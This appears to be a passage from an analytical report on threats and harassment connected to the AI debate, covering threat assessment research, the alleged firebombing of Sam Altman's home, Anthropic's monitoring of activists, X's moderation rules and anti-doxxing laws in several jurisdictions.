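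A threat is harder to prosecute if the sender typed it to a chatbot. The man near Seoul who told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters said he had been swearing at it as a joke. An American prosecutor would have to show that such a user knew there was a substantial risk that a person would read the words and take them seriously. Wide reporting that Anthropic passes threats to the police makes this easier to prove against later users. A threat in a customer support chat is a simpler case because the sender usually hopes a person will read it.

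### Whether a company's warnings are threats

In 2026 some critics accused the AI companies themselves of threatening violence. About a week after the firebombing, Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* asked why executives who say their product could end life on Earth don't go to jail "for making terrorist threats". In September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the computer scientist Newport responded to the company's staff in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He quoted Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction and another employee, Samuel Marks, who had written that more senior staff tended to be more worried.

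The critics point out that if the owner of a chemical plant announced a one in ten chance of poisoning the whole city and kept production going, people would demand that the authorities close it. The comparison with a doctor also fits Anthropic less well than it fits Yudkowsky, because Anthropic builds the AI, while a doctor doesn't cause the cancer.

But the owner of the plant would not have threatened anyone either. A true threat conveys an intent to commit violence, and Hubinger described a disaster that he wants to prevent and fears his company may fail to prevent. Newport himself summarizes it as a weapon that the company probably can't avoid "accidentally deploying", so even his version describes no intent to commit violence. Recklessness about the technology would not make the statement a threat, because recklessness in *Counterman* concerns the risk that other people will take the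 words as threatening violence.

The objection is really to what the companies do, which other kinds of law cover. Legislators can ban or license a dangerous product, and people it injures can sue. In such a lawsuit, the warnings could be evidence that the company knew of the danger. Despite the headline, Newport makes no legal claim in the body of his post. He supports a boycott and suggests that Congress act, and both suit his complaint better than a prosecution would.

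Treating the warnings as crimes would also encourage companies to hide what they know. Hubinger could have avoided the accusation by saying nothing, and the public would have been no safer. The case would be different if a company said it would release a system to kill people unless the government paid it. That would convey an intent to do harm, and claiming it was only a warning would be no defence.

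## How threat assessors judge who might act

Threat assessors, who include police officers, psychologists and company security staff, try to work out whether someone is moving towards an attack, even if that person has broken no law. They distinguish between making a threat and posing one. The man near Seoul who told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters made a threat, but the police judged that he posed no danger. Someone who has threatened nobody but quietly buys a gun and studies an executive's calendar does pose a threat.

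### What attackers did beforehand

The best-known evidence for this distinction comes from the US Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project, which examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The researchers collected court, police and mental health records on all of them and interviewed 24. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) presents the findings as a guide for local police.

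None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Of all 83 people studied, fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police. But about two thirds had said or written something suggesting that they were considering an attack. Some told relatives, friends or colleagues, which assessors call leakage. Others wrote only in a diary, so the two-thirds figure overstates how often somebody else could have raised the alarm.

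Threats can still matter when most attackers never make one. Suppose that among a million hostile people, 10 will attack someone, and only one of those 10 makes a direct threat first. Suppose 2,000 harmless people also make threats. Someone who has made a threat then has about a one in 2,000 chance of being an attacker, which is fifty times the one in 100,000 chance for the whole group. Fein and Vossekuil also point out that a quick response to threats may have stopped some people, who would then not appear in the study.

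A more serious limitation is that the project studied only attackers and people who came close to attacking. It can show that a trait is common among them, but not how many harmless people share it. About two thirds of them were socially isolated, for example, but so are many people who never hurt anyone. Business executives were the targets in only three of the 74 incidents, and the study ended before social media existed.

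### From grievance to preparation

Fein and Vossekuil found no profile of an assassin. The attackers were between 16 and 73 years old, nearly half had been to college, and few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. Their behavior was more similar. Almost all had a history of grievances, and more than half had suffered a major setback in the previous year, such as losing a job or a partner. The idea of an attack then developed over weeks, months or years. They chose a target, found out where the target would be, got a weapon and looked at the security. Some considered several targets and settled on whichever was easiest to reach.

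Assessors also look for fixation, a preoccupation with a person or cause that grows until it crowds out work and friends. One of the guide's examples combines fixation with leakage. A man repairing a toilet in his building noticed that a tenant had covered her walls with posters of a film actor. Another tenant later told him that the woman had said she and the actor would "both be dead in a week". When he read that the actor would soon appear in the city, he called the police. None of these facts would have meant much alone, and he learned all three by chance.

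Several checklists help assessors organise such signs. One of the best known, TRAP-18, is for assessing people who might commit terrorism alone. It has eight warning behaviours, including leakage, fixation and preparation, and ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance combined with moral outrage. Assessors are supposed to act on a single warning behaviour, but only to keep watch if they find a cluster of the longer-term characteristics. Researchers have tested the checklist mainly on small numbers of known cases and in hindsight, which makes signs easy to find. These tests reveal little about how many people with the same signs never attack anyone.

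Tools for predicting ordinary violence have been tested on far more people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled those tests in a 2012 review in the medical journal BMJ and found that about 41% of the people the tools rated as moderate or high risk later committed a violent offence. More than half of the warnings were therefore false, even in groups where violence is fairly common. Attacks are far rarer among people who are angry about AI.

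### Screening a million people

Suppose a million people post hostile messages about AI companies, and 10 of them will attack someone. A company screens them all with software that catches 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. This would be a remarkably good tool. It would flag 9 attackers, along with 1% of 999,990 harmless people, or about 10,000. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker would be

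9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) = 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. Spending five hours on each case would keep nearly 30 investigators busy for a year. For even half of the flagged people to be attackers, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 110,000.

The screen would still be useful as a first step, because a flagged person is about 90 times as likely to attack as the average hostile poster. That could justify having an analyst spend ten minutes reading the person's other posts, but not sending the police to 10,000 homes. If the analyst also caught 90% of the attackers and cleared 99% of the rest, about 8 attackers and 100 harmless people would remain, which a small team could investigate properly. In practice the analyst would do less well than this, because many of the posts that misled the software would mislead the analyst too.

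Nobody could be sure the software was this good either, because there are so few attacks to test it on. If it flagged nine of ten known attackers, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Classifiers of toxic language would do much worse than this imaginary screen at finding someone who is planning to hurt an executive, because they measure rudeness. If 30% of the million people wrote something toxic, matching the share of toxic posts in the Reddit communities described earlier, a classifier would flag 300,000 of them. It could also miss a polite attacker. These classifiers are better suited to helping moderators find insults.

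### The man charged with firebombing Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, has pleaded not guilty to charges over the attack on Sam Altman's home. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined the campaign group's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. It also says that he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Fortune reports that on December 3, 2025, he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

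Early in 2026 he joined Stop AI's server. Its moderators warned him after he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" (quoted in Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). The group says he then stopped posting.

Reporters for an AI podcast, The Last Invention, noticed the question and sent him a private message asking what he meant. According to Longview Investigations, which published their account, he replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. But Moreno-Gama was much more guarded in an interview with the podcast in late January. The host asked whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary, and he answered "no comment". Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much of a dent. He also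 said he disagreed with what Mangione did, though he found it "interesting" that many people had excused it. The host thought him "earnest" and "cogent".

Prosecutors say he then spent weeks preparing, and that he arranged a car, a gun, ammunition and kerosene and drove to California to find Altman (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that when police arrested the suspect, he had a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. In it he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". He also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. Villalobos does not give the time, so the email may have come too late to warn anyone.

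Before April 10, several people had each seen a little, but nobody is known to have put it all together. PauseAI's moderators had seen one ambiguous message, and Stop AI's had seen a question about their rules. The podcast's reporters had seen that question and the most alarming message, and had spoken to him at length. His lawyer says he began seeing a psychiatrist in February, but what he told the psychiatrist is private.

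The reporters were in the best position to warn the police or OpenAI, but their account doesn't mention doing so. A warning would have been reasonable, since Moreno-Gama had told them he was interested in killing executives. Not giving one would also have been understandable. People joke about Mangione online, Moreno-Gama retreated from talk of violence when they questioned him, and journalists who report sources to the police may find that other sources stop talking to them. In January there was also no known weapon or journey. A report would probably have led to a conversation with him or his family, which might have helped him or made no difference.

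The moderators were right to refuse to host talk of violence. Fein and Vossekuil advise investigators to ask whether the people around a potential attacker condone violence or reject it, and PauseAI and Stop AI both rejected it. But a rule against discussing violence can also leave moderators knowing less about someone who wants to discuss it. He went quiet after Stop AI told him the rule. PauseAI's usual procedure also nearly destroyed evidence. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of banning him, and stopped only when the group realised that investigators might need them.

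Moreno-Gama's lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, and has called the case "a property crime, at best". Prosecutors answer that nobody died only by luck. Psychosis would not rule out planning. In the Secret Service study, almost half of the subjects had a history of delusional ideas, and most of those who were mentally ill could still organise an attack. The courts must decide how ill he was and what he intended.

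In May, Judge Kenneth Wine ordered Moreno-Gama to stay in jail until trial. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but cited his long preparation and the danger to the public. Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and federal explosives and firearms charges. At the last reported hearing, on July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not seeking that for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. No verdict has been reported in either case.

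Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police were also looking for a possible helper, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since anyone might make one for a friend. In the Secret Service study, 67 of the 83 people had acted alone. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations, told Dawn that "lone wolves" is not an accurate term for attackers like these, because they are embedded in a "digital ecosystem". Both descriptions could fit someone who discusses extinction with hundreds of strangers but prepares an attack alone.

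### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

The alleged threat that kept OpenAI's San Francisco staff indoors on November 21, 2025, is harder to interpret. Techdirt, citing Wired, says that a former Stop AI member had allegedly expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and might have tried to get weapons. He had also announced that he was no longer part of the group. But a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was "no indication of active threat activity".

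Stop AI identified him the next day as one of its co-founders. The group said in a statement, quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The victim was afraid that he "might procure a weapon", but OpenAI's staff heard that he might already have tried to buy one. There may have been separate evidence of an attempt, or the story may have grown as people passed it on.

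According to Stop AI, he showed several warning signs within a short time. He broke with his friends, lost his position, became violent towards someone he knew and abandoned a principle the group was built on. People close to him noticed and spoke up, which is how leakage is supposed to help. But nearly all of this comes from an organisation that was in a dispute with him and had good reason to distance itself from him. He disappeared and has not responded publicly, and no attack by him on OpenAI has been reported.

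Locking the doors was a sensible response to this evidence because it took little effort and harmed nobody if the fear was mistaken. It is still unknown whether it was. He may never have intended to hurt anyone, or the publicity may have deterred him. He was still missing in April 2026. In July, קאהאן (2026) reported in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* that the disappearance of a leading activist, presumably the same man, was raising fears of a violent turn in the movement. Those fears have very little basis, because a man who has vanished may be planning something but may also be ill, ashamed or dead.

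### Why talk of extinction is a weak signal

Moreno-Gama told the podcast that advanced AI would probably end the human race. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, also fears extinction, so a security team there that investigated everyone with that fear would have to investigate its own colleagues.

A sign is useful only if attackers show it more often than other people do. To use invented numbers, suppose that 90% of future attackers in a group like PauseAI say that extinction is near, and so do 80% of the other members. The sign is only about 1.1 times as common among attackers, so it deserves no special attention. It raises a member's chance of being an attacker from one in 100,000 to about one in 90,000. Now suppose that 30% of future attackers ask whether they may discuss violence, but only 0.1% of other members do. That sign is 300 times as common among attackers and raises the same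 chance to about one in 330. Nearly everyone who asks is still harmless, but the question deserves a private reply from a moderator.

The message about midnight illustrates the difficulty. Many PauseAI members believe its first half. Its second half could be a call to violence, but it could also refer to writing to politicians or joining marches, which PauseAI constantly asks its members to do. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* describes his tone as hardening over the months and quotes phrases such as "a race to the grave". But reporters picked those phrases after his arrest, when they knew what to look for. A moderator reading the same server in December would have seen them among thousands of other gloomy messages.

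Changes in a person are more informative than how frightening the person's beliefs are. Someone becomes more worrying when he stops talking about what AI will do and starts talking about what he might do, or when his anger at an industry settles on one executive. Other warning signs are renouncing nonviolence while belonging to a group that insists on it, admiring a particular killer, cutting off friends after a personal loss, and above all buying weapons or finding out where a target lives. Software that scores one post at a time misses most of these changes. Friends, relatives and moderators are more likely to notice them, and they need someone to call who won't automatically treat a worried question as an accusation.

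### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

AI companies have begun to do some of this work themselves. The fullest account of Anthropic's efforts is Boguslaw's investigation for the American Prospect, which relies mainly on a job advertisement and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. The managers said Anthropic pays a firm called Samdesk for alerts about possible risks, which gave them about an hour's notice of the protest they steered an executive around. One manager said the aim was to move from reacting to incidents towards "predictive and preventative" work.

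The Wall Street Journal found that Anthropic had reported incidents to the police involving several people who were already among its "persons of interest". The advertisement that lists activism among the threats to investigate also mentions gathering information from public sources.

Boguslaw presents all this as a system for monitoring dissent. His evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its staff and offices and tracks some individuals, but not that it keeps files on peaceful protesters or has given their names to the police. The known reports to the police concern threats. It is also unclear what "activism" means in the advertisement. It may refer only to the risk that protests block a road, or it may mean that analysts study the protesters.

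The company's reasons are good but limited. Its staff have received threats, and the Secret Service study supports watching how someone's behaviour changes over time, because attackers rarely threaten their targets directly beforehand. Starting with people who have already done something alarming also greatly reduces the base-rate problem. Monitoring everyone who attends protests would remove that advantage, since almost none of them will ever hurt anyone.

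The main objection is that surveillance may frighten people away from lawful protest. Someone who thinks a company might record her name at a march, and perhaps pass it to the police, may stay at home. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert on a related problem. As AI companies "become more hated", the expert says, they will feel more pressure to report people to the police, even knowing that some of those people shouldn't be targets. A company that fails to report an attacker faces a scandal, but a harmless person who gets an unnecessary police visit usually has no way to hold the company accountable.

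Nobody has yet shown that Anthropic's monitoring has deterred anyone from protesting, and the effect would be hard to measure. But the company could reduce that risk without making its staff less safe. It could track the time and place of protests without recording who attends, explain publicly what behaviour makes someone a person of interest, and say when it stops monitoring people. Fein and Vossekuil's guide treats ending surveillance and closing a case as ordinary parts of an assessor's job, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether or how it removes people from its list.

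## What platform rules and anti-doxxing laws can do

Most people who face abuse over AI want a company such as X to remove a post, or a court to punish whoever published their address, and will never need a threat assessor. Both work best against one person who has committed one clearly prohibited act, and less well against the crowds responsible for much of the abuse.

### X's rules on private information and threats

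X's *Private Content* policy (2024) bans posting another person's home address, identity documents, private phone number, bank details or medical records without permission. It also bans threatening to reveal such information or offering a reward for it. Users may repeat information that is public elsewhere unless they do so abusively, but X may remove even a public home address because of the physical danger.

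In March 2024, X added "the identity of an anonymous user" to the list. VCPost's *Elon Musk's X Now Bans Revealing the Names of Anonymous Users* (2024) reports that the change followed a quarrel over a pseudonymous antisemitic cartoonist. Users had shared what they believed was the cartoonist's real name. The cartoonist's followers complained to Elon Musk, and X suspended many accounts, including some journalists', according to The Advocate.

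The new rule fits badly with the rest of the policy, which still classes names and places of employment as not private. Posting the real name of Tern, the imaginary blogger who works at a bank, breaks the rule, but naming only the bank may not, even though that might be enough for Tern's employer to identify the blogger. X says it considers why someone shares information, but it lists no exception for exposing an account that deceives people. It could therefore punish a user for revealing who posted the picture of a rifle as "John Doomer".

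X's *Violent Content* (2025) bans threats, incitement and praise for violence. It also bans wishes of harm, such as "I hope that chief executive dies", which American law usually protects. X may merely limit a post's reach if the target is unclear or the language is coded, and it allows satire and jokes between friends. Meta's *Violence and incitement*, which applies to Facebook and Instagram, focuses more on whether a threat is credible, and acknowledges that people often threaten violence without meaning it. Meta's approach is less likely to punish a careless joke, but it gives less protection to a target who can't tell whether a post is one.

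### From a report to a decision

Suppose a stranger posts the home address of Holt, the imaginary researcher. Anyone can report the post if it is clearly abusive, but otherwise X may wait to hear from Holt or a representative such as a lawyer. X acknowledges the report and hides the post from the person who reported it, according to X's *Singapore Online Safety Report 2025* (2025). Holt should therefore save a copy before she reports the post. X then prioritizes the reports that suggest the greatest risk of harm.

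X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes how the company handles reports of illegal content in the European Union. A moderator checks the post against X's own rules and, if it breaks none of them, against national law. Hard cases go to specialists and then to the company's lawyers. If X decides against a user who posted someone's address, it can make them delete the post and temporarily stop them from posting. It suspends accounts that exist only to publish private information. Users can appeal these penalties.

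It is less clear whether Holt could appeal if X left the address up. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, opened an investigation into whether X allows such appeals, as EU law requires. X is also fighting the regulator in court over its handling of users' complaints. Waterford News & Star's *Elon Musk's 'X' accuses media watchdog of damaging its reputation* reports that X lost its bid to pause an investigation into those complaints, and that the judge ordered it to pay costs.

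Letting users appeal a platform's decisions to an outside body seems worthwhile. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that independent bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving networks such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People probably appeal mainly when they have a strong case, so this doesn't mean half of all decisions are wrong.

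### Caitlin Roper's complaints

Caitlin Roper works for Collective Shout, an Australian activist group, and has no part in the debate over AI risk. In 2025 she campaigned against video games that glorify rape and sexual torture, and strangers responded with hundreds of abusive posts, mostly on X. *A.I. Is Making Death Threats Way More Realistic* (Hsu, 2025) describes pictures, apparently made with AI, of Roper hanging from a noose and screaming in flames. In some, she wore a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph.

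X removed some of the images and accounts. But it repeatedly told Roper that other posts depicting her violent death did not break its rules, according to The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a longer version of Hsu's article. When Roper posted some examples, X temporarily locked her account, saying she had broken its rule against gratuitous gore. Screenshots support her description of the lock. Neither X nor its owner, xAI, responded to Hsu's requests for comment.

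X's rules should have protected Roper, because they forbid targeting people with unwanted violent images. A moderator might have classed the pictures as satire or illustrated art, which X allows, but that would be a strange way to treat pictures of a real woman's death that someone had sent to her.

X's rule on gory images may explain the lock. Users can post very gory images to raise awareness only if they add a content warning, and it is unclear whether Roper added one. If she didn't, a moderator who saw only her post could have applied the rule correctly without realising that she was the victim. But X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) also says the company won't act against people who are clearly calling attention to others' harmful behaviour, as Roper was.

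Similar images could easily appear in the AI debate. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hsu that a single profile picture is now enough to replicate someone, so an abuser would need only the photograph on Holt's university page.

### What the removal figures show

One case can't show how often X gets such decisions wrong, and the company's own figures are hard to interpret. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* counts 8,979,107 reports about private content between July and December 2024. X removed 32,543 posts, about one for every 276 reports, and suspended 2,188 accounts. Human moderators made all of these decisions. The ratio may be low partly because many people can report the same post, and some users report posts because they dislike the author.

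Singapore's regulator, IMDA, avoided this problem by first checking that the posts broke each network's own rules. For its *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025*, testers then reported the posts from ordinary accounts. X acted on 74% of them, up from 54% a year earlier, and took five days on average, down from ten. Facebook acted on 81% and TikTok on 25%. A five-day wait may be tolerable for an insult, but it is too long for a home address, which hundreds of people could copy in an afternoon.

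The tests covered many kinds of harmful content, and X may do much worse on doxxing. In the year to March 2025, users in Singapore made 74,500 reports about private content, and X removed 316 items in response. If it caught 74% of the items that deserved removal, the number that deserved it was

316 ÷ 0.74 = 427

Nearly all the other reports would then have been duplicates or mistakes. That is possible, but X may also have missed many valid complaints. Over the same year X received about 118,000 reports of violent content from users in Singapore, not counting those from spam accounts, and removed nothing in response. X told IMDA that it acts only when it finds that a post breaks its rules. Its automated systems also find and remove many violent posts, but a user who reports a death threat probably shouldn't rely on X to deal with it.

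### What five laws forbid

Anti-doxxing laws offer a target another option when a network does nothing. The laws differ mostly in what the publisher must have intended.

| Law | What it forbids | State of mind required | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Publishing identifying information and thereby causing serious harm, fear or disruption | Intent that it be used to harm or harass, and at least reckless disregard of likely death, injury or stalking | The victim, by suing |
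| California | Distributing identifying information likely to lead to unwanted contact, injury or harassment | Intent to make someone fear for their safety, and the purpose of causing such contact or harm imminently | Prosecutors, or the victim by suing |
| Australia | Publishing personal data in a way that reasonable people would find menacing or harassing | No purpose of causing harm | Prosecutors |
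| Netherlands | Obtaining or spreading identifying data | The purpose of frightening people, causing them serious nuisance or seriously hindering their work | Prosecutors |
| EU directive of 2024 | Publishing personal data without consent | The purpose of inciting others to cause physical or serious psychological harm | Prosecutors, once member states have passed their own laws |

Illinois's *Civil Liability for Doxing Act*, in force since January 2024, has the most detailed safeguards. It exempts reporting crimes, constitutionally protected speech and protest, and giving information to the press. A court can order someone to stop publishing, but only on clear and convincing evidence of a continuing danger, and for no more than a year at a time. The court can also make anyone who brings a baseless suit pay the defendant's legal costs. Victims can sue anyone who directs others to dox them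 and knowingly profits from it.

California already treated doxxing as a crime, according to Plural Policy's *Doxing Victims Recourse Act* (2024), and in 2024 it also gave victims the right to sue. While the bill was pending, CalMatters (2024) reported that victims could claim up to $30,000 plus legal fees. The California Civil Code also lets victims ask the court to restrict access to the case records, so that suing doesn't publicise their address again.

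The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (2024) created the country's two doxxing offences. The basic offence carries up to six years in prison. The other carries up to seven and applies when the publisher chose the victims partly because of a characteristic such as race, religion or sex, according to Moray & Agnew's *Doxxing privacy laws with criminal implications*. The firm notes that even a name or photograph counts as personal data. In *Delivering stronger privacy protections for Australians*, Dreyfus announced a separate right to sue over serious invasions of privacy.

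The Dutch doxxing offence, Article 285d of the criminal code, took effect in January 2024. EU Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to comply. Its provisions on online harassment also protect men.

### Three situations

If a newspaper printed Tern's legal name because AI executives read the blog, much as Forbes named "Beff Jezos", none of the five laws would probably apply, because the paper wants to inform its readers and isn't trying to get anyone to hurt Tern. Illinois's law expressly exempts the press. An Australian editor would have to rely on reasonable people not finding the article menacing. X's rule is stricter than any of these laws, and a reporter who posted the name on X before the article appeared could lose access to the account.

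Suppose a user posts the home address of an OpenAI engineer and adds, "Go and make her regret it." X's rules forbid this, and all five laws probably would too, although in Illinois the engineer would have to show that the post had caused her real harm. If the user posts only the address and the words "she works on GPT-6", X should still remove it, but a prosecutor in California or the Netherlands would have a much harder case, because they would have to prove what the user was trying to achieve. Prosecution would be easier in Australia, where the test is how the post would look to reasonable people. In every country, someone would first have to find out who ran the account.

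Finally, suppose two thousand strangers each call Holt a fraud, once. Doxxing laws don't help her, because nobody has published her personal data. X's rules forbid malicious targeting and encouraging others to harass someone, but their examples of targeting mostly involve repeated posts, and X says it won't act on every insult. The EU directive comes closest to covering her case, because it requires states to criminalise joining with others in public threats or insults that are likely to cause someone serious psychological harm. But a prosecutor would have to show that a particular stranger had acted together with the others, which is difficult if each of them just saw the same post and got angry.

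Pile-ons like this are probably far more common than doxxing. In the second half of 2024, X received 69 million reports of abuse and harassment, nearly eight times as many as reports about private content. The gap in the law is partly deliberate, because punishing people for one rude remark each would mean punishing ordinary speech.

### The danger to journalism and protest

Critics say some doxxing laws already go too far. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Criminal Offences Relating to Doxxing in Australia are Broader than Required*, also published on Mondaq, warns that the Australian offences have no exemption for journalism or whistleblowing and could interfere with both. It adds that they might even cover a photograph of someone with their name.

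According to Moray & Agnew's explanation of the law, conduct is menacing or harassing only if it is threatening, or so persistently vexatious that it makes people afraid or limits their daily lives. Australian criminal law has used these terms since 2004, so courts have experience with them. A fair article about a powerful person would hardly meet that test. But a campaigner who wants to name a councillor before a vote on a data centre may not be able to afford a lawyer to confirm this, and may leave the name out. An express exemption like the one in Illinois would help, although part of it only exempts speech that is already protected, without defining which speech that is.

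American courts have disagreed about laws that restrict publishing addresses. In *Publius v. Boyer-Vine* (2017), a pseudonymous blogger had used public records to find the home addresses of California legislators who voted for gun controls, and posted them as a protest. A federal judge temporarily blocked the state from using its law against the blogger. In 2025, by contrast, New Jersey's highest court rejected journalist Charles Kratovil's challenge to Daniel's Law, which protects the addresses of judges and police officers. Kratovil had discovered that a city's police director lived far from the city, and the court accepted that he could report this without printing the street address. That seems a sensible compromise, because readers needed to know how far away the director lived but did not need his exact address.

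There seems to be no good evidence that any of these laws has reduced doxxing. Enforcement is also uneven. CalMatters found that over five years prosecutors filed 30 doxxing cases in Orange County and one in Sacramento County. Orange County has only about twice as many people, so the difference probably reflects prosecutors' priorities more than the amount of doxxing. Prosecutions are rare, according to CalMatters, because it is hard to prove who first posted the information and why. Civil suits require less proof, but they can't recover much from a defendant who has no money, and the victim may already have moved house by the time a court decides.

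### Protection that needs no law

Making an address hard to find is better than suing someone for publishing it. Data brokers collect and sell personal details, but many accept removal requests. Holt could send these requests before she publishes her next essay and repeat them every few months in case the records return. This won't help once someone has copied her address, and it can't remove every public record, but it would stop some people who act on impulse.

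Employers can take over much of the work that abuse creates. If Holt gets 400 hostile messages, a colleague can read them, save any threats and report them. A university lawyer can act as her representative when X requires a report from the person affected. X lets users mute words and accounts and filter their notifications. These tools reduce the distress of a pile-on but may hide a genuine threat, so someone else should keep checking the messages. Few of the harassed COVID-19 researchers in Science's survey got this kind of help.

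Forum moderators can deal with a crowd better than a court can, because they don't have to prove that any one member did something terrible. On LessWrong or the EA Forum, they could close a discussion in which two hundred people are insulting one author, or ask everyone to return to the author's argument. They should leave harsh criticism of the author's work alone, or members will reasonably suspect them of protecting their friends.

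People with large followings can act faster than any moderator by asking their followers to stop. Scott Alexander did so after the Times profile, whereas Jeff Dean took almost three months to publicly disown Gebru's critic Michael Lissack. Nobody has measured how well such requests work, and they won't stop someone who enjoys cruelty. But many people who join a pile-on probably think they are helping their side, and a request from someone they admire could change their minds. Someone with a large following could also criticise Holt's essay without quoting her post, and most of the 400 people who would otherwise have written to her would never find her account.
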